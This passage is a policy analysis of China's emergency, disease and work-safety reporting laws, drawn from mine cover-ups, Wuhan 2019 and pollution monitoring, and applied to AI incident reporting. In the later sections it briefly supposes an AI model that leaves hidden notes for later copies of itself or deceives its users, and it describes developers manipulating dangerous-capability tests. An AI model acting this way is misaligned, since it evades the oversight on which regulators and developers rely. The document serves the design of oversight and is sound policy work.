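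Coal mining shows the same mixture. China's official death rate fell from 3.85 per million tons of coal in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019. Cover-ups would have to be almost universal to explain the whole decline, which seems implausible. So strong incentives can make work safer and also encourage false reporting. The false reporting matters more for a reporting law. Fisman warns that if officials can manipulate a number as concrete as a body count, they can do more with anything vaguer. AI safety test results are much vaguer, because they depend on how the testers set up the test and interpret the answers.

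### How mines hide accidents

Yang and colleagues studied concealment more directly, using official investigations, court judgments and news reports to identify 180 cover-ups at Chinese coal mines, involving 1,053 deaths. In 153 cases, the mine tried to hide the whole accident. In the other 27, it admitted the accident but understated the deaths, and the false figure always lowered the accident's grade, usually by one step.

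For example, an explosion at the Babao mine in Jilin province killed 36 people in March 2013, but the first report gave 29, one short of the threshold for an "especially serious" accident. Either figure had to be reported to the national level, but the province would investigate an accident with 29 deaths, while the State Council would investigate one with 36. Thresholds make a reporting timetable workable, but they also let people work out exactly how much to hide to stay below them.

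Local officials were involved in 30 of the 180 cases, and far more often in the deadliest accidents.

| Deaths in the accident | Cover-ups found | Officials involved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 74 | 5 (7%) |
| 3–9 | 74 | 12 (16%) |
| 10–29 | 27 | 9 (33%) |
| 30 or more | 5 | 4 (80%) |

Investigators probably look harder at officials after a big accident, which may explain part of the rise. Incentives could also contribute. Higher-level officials are accountable for large death tolls too, so they have a reason to tolerate false reports from below, or even to demand them. The new ban on instructing others to misreport targets such demands, but the person best placed to enforce it may be the one who gave the instruction.

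About two-thirds of the mines in the concealment cases had all their licences, and 19% of the cases were at large mines. An AI regulator should therefore not assume that developers will report incidents just because they are big and well run.

Yang and colleagues conclude from 80 official investigation reports that punishment after a cover-up is lenient, because the authorities closed or suspended the mine in only 11% of cases. The punishment is not obviously lenient, since the authorities fined the company in 84% of cases and sent people to court in 61%. The more serious weakness may be that cover-ups take so long to be discovered. Only 27% were discovered within two days, and one in Henan province, after an accident that killed 24 miners, lasted more than three years. The real situation must be worse, because these figures leave out cover-ups that were never discovered.

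Babao also shows that a regulator loses early warnings when small incidents stay hidden. State Council investigators found that the mine had concealed six deaths in five accidents in 2012, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Coal mine found to have concealed numerous deaths and accidents*. The mine had also failed to report three gas explosions in 2013, before the one that killed 36 people. The investigators learned of those three explosions only after the disaster.

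### When silence is cheaper

Article 95 also sanctions officials whose poor precautions led to an emergency, who issued warnings too late or who handled the event badly. A prompt and honest report may be the first evidence against them, so they can have a reason to hide the accident in the hope of escaping a penalty.

Let *A* be the penalty for the accident, *S* the extra penalty for hiding it, and *p* the chance that the truth comes out. The penalty is *A* for someone who reports the accident and, on average, *p* × (*A* + *S*) for someone who hides it. Someone who cares only about the penalties is therefore better off hiding the accident whenever *p* is below *A* / (*A* + *S*).

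Suppose an official would lose 8 points, in promotion and reputation, if the accident became known, and 2 more if found to have hidden it. The official then does better by hiding it unless the chance of discovery is above 80%. Raising the extra penalty for hiding from 2 to 8 would lower this threshold to 50%. If the government instead kept that penalty at 2 and cut the loss from 8 to 2 only for officials who report promptly, the threshold would fall to 20%, because an official who hides the accident still risks losing the full 10. To reach 20% through harsher punishment alone, the government would have to raise the extra penalty from 2 to 32.

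The Emergency Response Law sets *S*, the extra penalty for concealment, at zero for companies. A company caught hiding an accident faces about the same penalty as if it had reported it, so by this arithmetic hiding the accident lowers the expected penalty unless discovery is certain. For officials, *S* is above zero but applies only if the concealment did damage. The death ceilings very sharply raised *A*, the penalty that follows an honest report, at a single number of deaths, and false figures clustered at that number.

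Companies do seem to make this calculation. Investigation reports often cite the cost of halting production as a motive, along with lost wages and an upcoming political event such as a Party meeting. After an accident killed three miners at the Baiyun mine in Hunan province in 2013, the owner offered each family 1.3 million yuan, when the official compensation standard was about 620,000. Each family would get 1 million at once, 200,000 after a month of silence and the last 100,000 after five months. The families agreed to say that the men had died of a stomach illness. The owner was thus willing to pay roughly 2 million yuan above the standard to conceal the three deaths.

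Governments could change these numbers by making discovery more likely and treating prompt reporters more leniently. There is decent evidence for the first part. Members of the public exposed the Xingcheng collapse. Li Yizhong, then head of the national work safety regulator, asked for more such tips at a news conference covered by Insurance Journal (2008). Li said that some tips had revealed officials with unlawful investments in coal mines, which give them a motive for concealment that would not show up on any reporting form. Yang and colleagues recommend involving trade unions and the media, and sending accident reports to every level of government at once.

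There is less evidence for gentler treatment. Studies outside China have found that employees fail to report between 29% and 81% of work injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear the consequences. Researchers often recommend removing the incentives to misreport, but Yang and colleagues note that few have tested whether this works. A company that expects leniency may also take less care. A sensible rule would lower the penalty for honest mistakes reported promptly and keep the full penalty for recklessness.

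For AI, reporting rules would probably have to rely mostly on gentler treatment, because discovery is so unlikely. After a mine explosion, victims' families or any worker on the shift might call a regulator. Perhaps only a handful of employees know about a bad result on an unreleased model, and many of them may want the release to go ahead. If reporting the result would mean months of delay and staying quiet would have no consequences, a fine for concealment would help only if the regulator had another way of finding out.

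## Does direct online reporting get information past local officials?

Direct online reporting is the revised Emergency Response Law's main remedy for local officials who hold back bad news, because a city cannot delay a report that higher levels of government can already read. But the law makes local governments responsible for entering the reports. China has run a similar network for infectious diseases since 2004. The network made reports of known diseases much faster, but it did badly in December 2019, when COVID-19 was new and local officials decided which cases were entered in it.

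### A line for governments

The revised law requires local governments to use direct online or automatic rapid reporting, where conditions allow, in three situations: after an emergency (Article 17), when they issue a public alert about an approaching one (Article 64), and before or after a public security incident (Article 69). Article 62 covers an earlier stage, when a government thinks a serious emergency may occur. It mentions neither method, so a county that has only a forecast can report it through ordinary channels.

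In the chemical leak that kills ten people, a direct online report could save the six hours that the news may take to reach the national regulator from the county. It would not help if the county filed no report, or if the plant manager never called the county.

Automatic rapid reporting takes the choice away from the county, because an instrument sends the report. However, it only works for hazards an instrument can measure, such as a rising river. The law also lets a government use either method, so a county can comply with a system in which its own staff decide what to send.

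Article 59 might do more to get information past local officials. It requires the State Council to build a single national information system for emergencies. Counties, cities and provinces must set up or designate their own systems and connect them to those of higher and lower governments, specialist institutions, monitoring stations and "key enterprises" (重点企业). Under Article 33, data on registered sources of danger must go into the system too.

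The law does not define "key enterprise" or specify what data the connection carries. If a chemical plant's pressure readings flowed into the system, officials could see the chlorine tank's rising pressure on Monday without anyone deciding to report it. But a county could connect a plant by giving it a login and a form to fill in after an accident, which would add very little.

Either way, the company connects to the local government's system, and the law gives it no direct channel to the central government. Under Articles 60 and 78, a company reports locally, and the local government decides what to pass on. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services, runs its own reporting channels under other rules.

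### From the post to the internet

The model for direct online reporting is the disease network that China built after SARS. From the 1950s to the mid-1980s, counties mailed monthly case totals to the city, which sent them on to the province and then the health ministry. This took 30 to 40 days, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Some areas then got computers, but the figures still had to pass through every level, which made it hard to spot an outbreak early.

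The online network replaced this in early 2004. The central government paid 250 million yuan and local governments 480 million, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. By April 2014 every disease control centre used it, along with 98% of health facilities at or above county level and 94% of township facilities. It covered 39 diseases.

*Zoonotic diseases in China* describes how a case moves through the network. A doctor who diagnoses a listed disease fills in a standard form, which the hospital's infectious disease staff check and submit online. The local disease control centre verifies it, and local epidemiologists then investigate. The deadline is two hours for cholera, plague, anthrax and SARS, and 24 hours for the other diseases.

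The local centre can query an entry, but officials in Beijing can already see it. According to *Epidemiology of Imported Infectious Diseases, China, 2005–2016*, disease control centres at all levels can use the data, and hospitals can download the resulting reports. The same article says that reporting has become much faster and more complete since 2004.

The network has a good but imperfect record for listed diseases. *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* (Xiang, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports that evaluations between 2005 and 2015 found hospitals failed to report 4–23% of cases. In November 2019, a month before doctors in Wuhan noticed anything unusual, China's disease control centre alerted the public to pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. Plague is easy for a reporting system to handle because doctors know what it is, the law lists it, and nobody has to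 decide whether it matters.

### A disease that is not on the list

Health officials knew that a new disease would not be on the list, so in 2004 they added a category for pneumonia of unknown cause. A patient qualified if they had a fever above 38°C, signs of pneumonia on a chest scan, certain white blood cell results, no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics, and no other explanation for the illness. Doctors could decide for themselves how to apply the last criterion, according to *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems*.

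More people had to review these cases than a case of cholera. The doctor told a supervisor, who told a director, who decided whether to consult a committee of experts. The committee then decided whether to report the case. Until 2013, expert committees at the county, city and provincial levels also had to consider a case before the national centre became involved, according to *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology, China*.

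In a study by Xiang and colleagues, trained officers spent three months in 2016 checking the records of patients admitted with acute respiratory infections to two hospitals in Anhui province. Of 2,619 patients, 335 met the definition of pneumonia of unknown cause, but the hospitals had reported none of them to the national system.

In 307 interviews about the unreported cases, doctors mostly said they had not known about the system (76%) or had not understood the definition (53%), so politics does not seem to explain the underreporting. At one hospital, none of the 37 doctors interviewed had heard of the system. The last national training had been in 2008.

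One case did get through the hospital's committee and reached the local disease control centre. The patient tested negative for influenza, and nobody entered the case in the national system. If anything, the negative test should have prompted closer attention to an unexplained pneumonia.

Two hospitals in one province are a small sample, but missing all 335 cases of unexplained pneumonia is very different from missing 4–23% of cases of listed diseases. Some of the difference may arise because the law required hospitals to report the listed diseases, while only national guidelines covered unexplained pneumonia.

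China tried removing the committees during the H7N9 bird flu outbreak of 2013, when health authorities let doctors report unexplained pneumonia without a committee's approval. Doctors reported 1,118 cases in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years. That is more than a hundred times the earlier weekly rate, though doctors were presumably also more alert during an outbreak. The reports soon strained the laboratories and investigators. The authorities brought the committees back, and reporting fell again.

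I think the definition was a bigger problem than the committees. It fitted 13% of the respiratory patients in the two Anhui hospitals, and nearly all of that 13% presumably had an ordinary illness. Xiang and colleagues estimate that if China's more than 20,000 hospitals reported every patient who met the definition, the total would be hundreds of thousands of cases a year.

### Who controlled the entries in Wuhan

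A team from China CDC and its partners published the Anhui findings in September 2019. Three months later, doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with pneumonia they could not explain.

The fullest account of what happened to their reports is a New York Times investigation by Steven Lee Myers (2020), reprinted in the NZ Herald. On 16 December 2019, Ai Fen, a doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, saw a patient whose fever did not respond to any medicine. That patient could have met the definition of unexplained pneumonia within days. By 30 December local disease control offices had counted 25 such cases, but the first entries in the national network date from 3 January.

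Some doctors said they had not known how to report a disease that was not on the list. The hospitals had also got used to asking local health officials before reporting anything troublesome, apparently to avoid embarrassing local leaders. This may have done little harm in ordinary years, but in December 2019 it meant that a network designed to bypass local officials depended on their permission.

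The officials used that power. On 3 January, an official from a district disease control centre told a hospital doctor that "we should report only after superiors had notified us". From the same day, the city's criteria counted only patients who had been to the Huanan seafood market or had close contact with a patient who had been there. These criteria excluded the cases that would have shown the virus spreading more widely. City and provincial health authorities also had to confirm each case. For most of the first half of January, Wuhan reported no new infections.

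Hospitals were supposed to use the direct reporting system automatically, but Feng Zijian, a deputy director of China CDC, said it was "not activated that expeditiously", according to The China Project's *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan* (2020). Feng had helped to design a national outbreak drill in July 2019, in which more than 8,200 officials practised tasks including notifying Beijing.

Earlier entries might not have been enough, because the first expert teams from Beijing also misjudged the outbreak, according to Swaine (2020). Still, one study that Myers cites found that acting a week earlier in mid-January could have cut infections by two-thirds.

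### What the 2025 laws changed

The revised infectious diseases law, in force since September 2025, addresses unlisted diseases. Hospitals, disease control centres and their staff must now report a new disease, or a sudden one of unknown cause, through the online network within two hours, the same deadline as for plague. Doctors can report a disease without identifying it, but they still have to recognise that it is unusual.

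The law also requires reports to go to several authorities at once. The local disease control centre has two hours to verify such a report and pass it to the local health authorities and the centre above. Those health authorities must immediately tell their own government, the health authorities one level up and the national health authorities, all at the same time. A mayor who wants to keep an outbreak quiet would have to stop the report before it reached higher levels, and the law bans anyone from interfering.

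The Public Health Emergency Response Law, in force since November 2025, extends this approach to mass poisonings and other health emergencies, but only health institutions have to use the online network.

| Who finds the problem | Where the report goes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and other health institutions | The online network, or the local disease control centre if they cannot get online | Two hours |
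| Testing laboratories | The local disease control centre | Two hours |
| Other organisations, if the problem is their own | The local disease control centre and the industry's regulator | Immediately |
| Anyone else | The local government, a relevant department or the disease control centre | Immediately |

For example, a biotechnology company that accidentally releases a pathogen tells the local centre and its regulator, while the hospital that treats the first victim enters the case online. So even in public health, where direct reporting is most developed, a company that causes an emergency has to report through local offices.

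The new law is tougher on concealment than the Emergency Response Law. Officials who hide or delay a report face a disciplinary sanction even if they caused no damage. The law also penalizes companies for hiding their own health emergencies, with a warning and, if the consequences are serious, a small fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

Other changes rely less on people deciding to report. The infectious diseases law calls for the network to collect diagnoses and laboratory results from hospital computers automatically. This should work well for known diseases, but laboratory tests detect only what they are designed to detect. Surveillance rules issued in December 2025 therefore add cruder signals, including, according to Yang, the number of visits to fever clinics and online sales of medicines.

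Counting fevers doesn't require a diagnosis, so these signals could reveal a disease that has no name yet. But they are very noisy. Twenty-five pneumonia patients would barely have shown up in midwinter fever counts for Wuhan, a city of millions.

Yang expects China to handle the next new disease better than it handled COVID-19, but thinks the uncertain first days will still be the hardest part. That seems right, because the 2025 laws keep the principle of reporting by territory, and local leaders still have reasons to hope that an odd cluster of cases will go away. The laws are little more than a year old, so there isn't much evidence yet about how hospitals use them.

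### Taking officials out of the chain

Air pollution offers a clearer test of what happens when officials lose control of the data. China used to rely on local officials for its pollution figures, then switched to monitors that measure the air and report automatically. Cities switched on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses those dates to estimate how inaccurate the old figures were.

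Greenstone and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity, which compares the pollution figures reported just before a city changed its monitors with those reported just after. Changing the monitors doesn't make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in reported pollution must come from the measuring or the reporting. They ran 654 of these comparisons.

They found that reported levels of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests the old figures had led them to protect themselves too little.

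Deliberate manipulation probably explains much of the jump, though poor old equipment could also have contributed. Random equipment errors should make some cities look cleaner and others dirtier, but the estimates were positive in more than 70% of cities, according to the American Economic Association. Thirty-three of these positive estimates were statistically significant. Greenstone and colleagues also reported in a 2020 working paper that under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, where officials had more to hide.

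This is good evidence that automatic reporting can get information past local officials, but much weaker evidence that direct online reporting can, because a person still types in the report. PM10 reporting was also unusually easy to automate, because everyone had agreed in advance what to measure and a machine could measure it without human judgment.

The disease network fits the same pattern. It worked well for cholera and plague, which have names and standard tests, but badly for a pneumonia that doctors had to identify using their own judgment. These channels seem to work when the signal is defined in advance and measuring it takes little discretion. It also helps if the people the signal might embarrass do not control the measuring instrument.

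### Which AI signals could travel this way?

Some signals from AI systems meet these conditions, but the most worrying ones mostly do not.

| Signal | Defined in advance? | Measured without discretion? | Fit for automatic reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Security alert | For known types of attack | Software raises the alert, but staff judge whether it is real | Good for a short list of events |
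| Score on a standard test | If a regulator fixes the test and the threshold | Only if the regulator also controls how the developer runs it | Fair |
| Novel behaviour seen by one researcher | No | No | Poor |

Outages are the easiest incidents to report automatically because servers already count failed requests. A regulator could ask for an automatic report whenever more than a certain share of requests fail for ten minutes. This would be useful if hospitals or banks depended on the model. But an outage is seldom an early sign of AI danger, and a model that is deceiving its users may run without interruption.

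Security alerts are more valuable. If someone copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to an outside server, software can detect the large transfer and report it within seconds. If another company owns the data centre, that company could run the detector, which would make it harder for the developer to switch off. Most alerts are false alarms, though, so automatic reporting would have to cover only a few serious events and leave the rest to the developer's staff.

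Test scores are much easier to manipulate than pollution readings, though they look just as objective. A regulator might require a report whenever a model scores above 60% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Without falsifying a number, the developer could avoid or delay the report by testing an early version, giving the model less time or fewer tools, or putting off the test until after the release. Wuhan's officials similarly kept their case count down by choosing whom to count. A regulator could prevent some of the manipulation by developers by running the test itself on a version it picks.

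The hardest case is a behaviour that nobody expected. Suppose a researcher notices a model leaving hidden notes for later copies of itself. No standard test checks for this and no sensor will report it, so the researcher has to decide that it matters and then convince a supervisor, who may think it is a bug. A doctor in December 2019 with a patient whose fever would not come down was in roughly the same position.

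A regulator could add a category for unexplained AI behaviour, as China did for unexplained pneumonia. The Anhui study suggests that researchers would ignore it unless trained to use it. The definition would also have to be narrow enough to exclude the oddities researchers see every day, and no committee inside the company should have the power to block a report.

Direct reporting would be easier to manage in AI because far fewer organizations would send reports. The 2013 experiment overwhelmed the laboratories because thousands of hospitals could send in cases, and each case needed testing. If 20 developers of the most advanced models each sent five reports a week, a central office would have 100 to read, which a small team of engineers could manage. The office could then let researchers report directly and tolerate many false alarms.

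Regulators could also borrow the idea behind the fever counts. A developer's systems could automatically report how often staff stop a training run for safety reasons, or how often monitoring software blocks a model's actions. A sudden rise would give officials a reason to call the developer, although they could not tell from the counts alone what was wrong.

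## How are people who report hazards protected and rewarded?

A person, rather than an instrument, has to report a strange illness or an AI model that behaves oddly, and that person often has something to lose. The Emergency Response Law protects people who complain that someone has neglected an emergency duty, but offers nothing comparable to people who simply report a hazard. China's health and work safety laws are more generous, though neither clearly covers an engineer at an AI developer.

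### A complaint and a hazard report

Article 9 of the revised law lets any person or organisation complain when someone fails to carry out emergency duties or carries them out badly. Whoever receives the complaint must immediately investigate and tell the complainant the result, or pass the matter to the right body. Officials must protect the complainant's lawful rights and keep their details confidential.

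A hazard report under Article 60 concerns the danger itself, as when a worker at the chemical plant calls the county about rising pressure in the chlorine tank. If the county ignores the call and the worker tells the city so, the worker is making a complaint. The law requires the worker to report the hazard and merely permits the complaint, yet it expressly protects the worker's identity only in the complaint.

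Article 85 may give people who report hazards a little protection. It allows officials to use personal information collected in emergency work only for that work, and normally requires them to destroy it afterwards. The name of the person reporting is arguably such information. But an official who phones the plant to check a report and mentions who made it could say that this was part of the emergency work.

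The worker might also be able to complain about the plant. According to Wei's comparison of the texts, both drafts listed whose neglect people could complain about, including "relevant organisations" and their staff. The final version drops the list and covers any neglect of emergency duties. A company that leaves a hazard in place is arguably neglecting its duty under Article 35. Officials may read the complaint provision more narrowly, because Tang's speech presented the complaint system mainly as a way for the public to supervise governments. If the wider reading is right, a worker who wants confidentiality would do better to complain that the plant has failed to fix the tank, and mention the pressure reading as evidence.

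### From "higher-level" to "relevant"

The legislative committee's published reports do not explain why the final text replaced "higher-level" (上级) authorities with "relevant" (有关) ones. The reason may be harmless. A complaint about a company has no obvious "higher level" to go to, and the local regulator may be the quickest body to act.

The change still leaves people who complain about a county worse off. Under the drafts, their complaints would have gone to the city or higher. A "relevant" government could be the city, but it could also be the county itself, and a city office that receives a complaint might decide that the county should handle it. If the county does handle it, confidentiality protects them little, because the office keeping the secret is the one they complained about.

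### What the law leaves out

The law sets no specific penalty for retaliation. Article 95 does not list exposing or punishing a complainant among the failures for which it sanctions officials. A higher agency could order an office that leaked a complainant's name to correct its failure, but the disclosure could not be undone. The ban on obstructing reports might cover a manager who takes away a worker's phone, but it probably does not cover one who dismisses the worker a month after the call.

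The Public Security Administration Punishments Law, China's main law on minor offences, protects people who report hazards only in narrow cases. Under its revised version, in force since January 2026, an offence carries a heavier penalty if it was committed in retaliation against someone who reported wrongdoing. This covers beating the person, for example, but not dismissing them or withholding a bonus, which are not offences under the law. The law also allows up to ten days' detention for retaliating against a witness, but that term does not obviously include someone who reported a hazard.

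Article 15 is vague about rewards. It provides commendation or reward for "outstanding contributions" to emergency work, under other state rules, but sets no amounts and does not specify who decides. Its scope is broader than that of the 2007 law, which offered rewards to citizens who did well in rescue work or in keeping order. Still, the contribution of a technician whose early call prevents a leak is harder to see than that of a rescuer who carries people out of a flood, because the leak never occurs.

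The law also gives no immunity for an honest mistake. If a worker reports a dangerous gauge reading, the plant stops work for a day, and the gauge turns out to be faulty, no provision protects the worker from a claim for the lost production. Article 101, which lawmakers added in June 2024, refers to the general rules on necessity, which can excuse people who cause damage while escaping danger, but only if the danger is already occurring. The article could help a worker who breaks a lock to reach a leaking valve, but it would not help one who breaks a confidentiality agreement to report a reading that suggests a leak may happen.

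### Li Wenliang and the word "knowingly"

The law is more definite about false information. Article 7 forbids fabricating false information about an emergency or intentionally (故意) spreading it. Article 97 penalises people who fabricate and spread such information, or who spread it knowing (明知) it is false. They receive a warning and an order to correct what they did. If the consequences are serious, the authorities can suspend the offender's business or revoke its licence, and public employees also face a disciplinary sanction.

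There is a good reason for a ban like this. In 2025, police in Sichuan found that a man trying to gain followers online had invented a report of a large fire with casualties at a corroded chimney. But an early warning can look much like a hoax, especially to an official who does not want to hear it.

Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, is the best-known example. On 30 December 2019 he told a chat group of former medical classmates that seven people linked to the Huanan seafood market had SARS. On 3 January the police had him sign a letter of admonition saying that the message was untrue and had seriously disturbed social order. His death from COVID-19 in February 2020 caused frustration across the country, according to DW's *China unveils new protections for health whistleblowers*. Yang points out that neither Li nor Ai Fen, the doctor at the same hospital who had seen an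 early patient, fully understood the outbreak at the time. They became symbols because of how the authorities treated them, which showed that officials put stability and control of the story before openness.

The one error in Li's message was calling the disease SARS, when it was caused by a close relative of the SARS virus. An official could therefore call the message false, but Li had seen and believed a laboratory report that named the SARS coronavirus. Article 97 applies only to people who know that their information is false, so a person in Li's position would not be liable under it.

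However, the penalty article of the 2007 law already contained the word "knowingly", so that requirement was in force when the police summoned Li. The 2024 law changed the general ban, which had not mentioned intent. Under the old wording, a person who passed on an honest error broke the ban, even though no penalty applied, so the police had some basis for saying that the person had acted illegally. Adding "intentionally" to Article 7 mostly removes that basis.

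The police can also use Article 29 of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law to detain someone for five to ten days, and add a fine of up to 1,000 yuan, for intentionally spreading rumours or falsely reporting a danger or an epidemic. Minor cases bring up to five days' detention or a fine. The 2025 revision helps by putting "intentionally" directly before "spreading rumours", where the old version had it only later in the sentence. But the phrase could still require either that someone knew the rumour was false or only that they meant to send the message, which Li certainly did. "Knowingly", in Article 97, leaves less room for the second reading.

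Even a perfectly clear rule might not have helped Li, because the police never imposed a formal penalty. They gave him a letter of admonition, which is not one of the four main penalties listed in the law (warnings, fines, detention and the loss of a licence). A knowledge requirement limits whom the police can punish, but it does not reliably stop them from calling in a doctor for questioning, which can last eight hours, or 24 in a complicated case that might lead to detention. The doctor's colleagues will probably hear about it and may become less willing to report hazards themselves.

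A doctor in the same position today would have a good legal defence and some official support. In January 2020 a commentary on the Supreme People's Court's social media account argued for tolerating information that is basically true and not malicious. In March central investigators found that the letter to Li was improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it. But by then Li was dead and the virus had spread around the world. A more useful protection would require the police to ask a qualified expert whether a warning is plausible before they summon the person who gave it.

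### Health law protects people who are wrong

The health laws of 2025 explicitly protect people who make honest mistakes in reporting. Under Article 51 of the revised infectious diseases law, the state rewards people and organisations that promptly find and report a new disease, or a sudden one of unknown cause. If an investigation rules out an outbreak, whoever reported it bears no legal liability. Wang Hesheng, then head of the national disease control agency, told legislators in October 2023 that the draft would create incentives for reporting and exempt those who report from liability.

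The exemption applies to people whose alarm turns out to be false, as Caixin Global's *China Revises Infectious Disease Law to Better Protect Individual Rights* (2025) correctly says. Xinhua's *China revises law to strengthen infectious disease prevention, control* (2025) reads as if it applied to the people who earn the rewards. The difference matters because most early alarms about a new disease are false.

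Article 51 does not require the person reporting to act in good faith. Read literally, it protects someone who reports an invented outbreak to harm a rival. A separate article sets fines of up to 1,000 yuan for people and 20,000 yuan for organisations that deliberately fabricate or spread false epidemic information, and the authorities would probably use it against a hoaxer. Leaving out a good-faith test also helps honest doctors, because they do not have to prove what they believed.

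The law also lets the authorities fine a hospital up to 100,000 yuan for interfering with a doctor's report and, in serious cases, suspend the staff responsible from practice for six months or more. People who expose violations of the law get confidentiality, and a reward if the authorities confirm their claims. The Public Health Emergency Response Law extends the exemption for mistaken reports to mass poisonings and other health emergencies, but offers no special reward for reporting them.

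The exemption has two limits. First, it applies only to reports, which members of the public are supposed to make to a disease control centre, a hospital or the disease control authorities. Lawmakers added the authorities to this list in April 2025 so that they would hear sooner. A message to former classmates is not a report to any of these, so Article 51 might not have protected Li. Second, the exemption covers only legal liability, so a hospital director annoyed by a false alarm can still pass the doctor over for promotion.

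### Work safety pays for tips

Work safety law has clearer rewards and a real ban on retaliation. The Work Safety Law forbids an employer to cut the pay of employees, or dismiss them, for criticising or reporting its work safety. National measures from 2018 set cash rewards for people who give their names and whose information proves correct:

- For a major hazard or an illegal operation, the reward is 15% of the resulting fine, with a minimum of 3,000 yuan and a maximum of 300,000.
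- For a concealed accident, it is 30,000 to 60,000 yuan for each hidden death, depending on the accident's grade, up to the same maximum.

Regulators may have changed these amounts since 2018. The rewards are large for a miner but small compared with what mine owners will pay to keep people quiet. At the 2018 rates, someone who exposed the three hidden deaths at the Baiyun mine would have earned 120,000 yuan, while the owner offered the families roughly 2 million yuan extra. The formula also pays much less for preventing an accident than for exposing one. Someone who reports a hazard that leads to a 50,000 yuan fine earns 7,500 yuan.

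A broader policy covers insiders in any industry, which could in principle include AI companies. In September 2019, less than four months before the police summoned Li, the State Council issued guiding opinions on market supervision. They called for a system for whistleblowers and internal informants, with large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or major risks. But the opinions are instructions to government departments, and an employee could not rely on them in court.

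Local governments have added their own schemes. In September 2020, Beijing's city government said it would reward health workers who disclose important information about a looming emergency, and would guarantee their safety and legal rights, DW reported.

| Route | Identity kept confidential | Reward | Exempt if mistaken | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard report, Emergency Response Law (Art. 60) | Not expressly | Only for "outstanding contributions" | No | None named |
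| Complaint, Emergency Response Law (Art. 9) | Yes | Only for "outstanding contributions" | No | General duty to protect rights |
| Disease report, infectious diseases law (Art. 51) | Not expressly | For new or unexplained diseases | Yes | Ban on interfering with reports |
| Report of a violation, infectious diseases law (Art. 98) | Yes | If confirmed | No | General duty to protect rights |
| Report, Public Health Emergency Response Law (Art. 32) | Not expressly | Only for "outstanding contributions" | Yes | Ban on interfering with reports |
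| Work safety report | Yes | 3,000 to 300,000 yuan | No | Ban on dismissal and pay cuts |

There is little evidence on how well these schemes work. Tips from the public exposed the collapse at the Xingcheng mine, so some people are willing to report. The rewards in the infectious diseases law are too new to judge. Rewards and immunity would do little to make doctors like those in Anhui report, because most of them did not know about the reporting system. They would be more useful in a place like Wuhan, where doctors knew something was wrong and had reason to fear saying so.

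### An engineer at an AI developer

Suppose an engineer testing an unreleased model finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and the managers decide to release the model anyway. The engineer has signed a confidentiality agreement, and the company treats its test results as trade secrets.

If Article 60 applies to the result, the engineer must report it immediately. A contract should not be able to forbid a report the law requires, and a Chinese court would probably agree. But the Emergency Response Law does not say that the duty to report overrides confidentiality, and its trigger, an "abnormal condition", is vague. If a court later decided the test result was not such a condition, the report would have been voluntary and the engineer might have broken the agreement.

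Trade secret law adds to the risk, because disclosing a secret in breach of a confidentiality duty can lead to a lawsuit and, in serious cases, prosecution. The engineer could lower the risk by reporting only what the model can do, how often it did it and when the company plans to release it. The authorities need those facts, but not the code or the model's weights. They could demand any further information from the company under Article 83, which requires them to keep it confidential. Article 60 has no matching rule for information that someone volunteers.

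The engineer's safest route under the current law is probably to complain to a national ministry under Article 9, if one will take the complaint, that the company has failed to deal with a known hazard. Such a complaint at least brings an investigation, an answer and a promise of confidentiality.

However, confidentiality works badly in a small group. Thousands of people may work at a mine, but perhaps eight saw this test result, and only two of them argued against the release. Once an official calls to ask about that model, the managers can guess who reported it. A regulator could make guessing harder by asking every large developer for its latest biological test results at the same time, so that the request doesn't reveal that there was a tip.

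The law is weakest at protecting engineers from dismissal once the company knows who made the report. Chinese labour law lets a company dismiss an employee without compensation for seriously breaking its rules, which would usually include its confidentiality rules. The Work Safety Law bans retaliation for reports about the employer's work safety, so it would protect an engineer who reported faulty wiring in the data centre, but probably not one who reported what the model could do.

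If an AI regulator copied the work safety reward formula, an engineer who reported that a company had hidden a dangerous test result would get 15% of the company's fine. No fine clearly applies to hiding such a result, so the engineer would get the minimum reward of 3,000 yuan, far less than the cost of losing the job. Even the maximum of 300,000 yuan might not persuade a well-paid engineer who expects other developers to hear about the report. Protection from dismissal, or pay while the engineer looks for other work, would probably do more than a reward.

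If the authorities do nothing, the engineer might go to a journalist. This is much riskier, because the exemptions in the health laws do not cover it and the company could more easily claim that the engineer had disclosed its secrets. Journalists face risks too. *Revised Chinese law sparks concerns over tighter news reporting controls during emergencies* (Aw, 2024) describes how local officials shoved state broadcaster reporters away from the site of a deadly gas explosion in Hebei in March 2024. The officials apologised after the national journalists' association complained. The government told Aw that the revised law protects reporters' right to conduct interviews, and one state media reporter welcomed the changes. But other reporters would not give their full names for fear of reprisal, and an engineer with a confidentiality agreement has more to fear than they do.

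## Does the duty to report cover an early sign of AI danger?

The engineer must report the test result if it counts as an emergency, or as an abnormal condition that may lead to one. The Emergency Response Law was not written with AI hazards in mind, so officials would have to apply its general wording. That wording is broad enough to cover most early signs of AI danger, meaning evidence that a system could cause serious harm, found before the harm occurs. But it is also so vague that a developer who doesn't want to report can usually make a plausible argument that the law doesn't require it.

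### The definition, applied to a model

Article 2 of the revised law defines an emergency as an event that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious social harm, requires emergency measures, and belongs to one of the law's four categories.

The requirement that an event be sudden fits test results poorly. A model gets better at biology over weeks of training, and the test only measures the result. However, Article 60 also covers abnormal conditions that come before a sudden event, and an attack by someone using the model would certainly be sudden.

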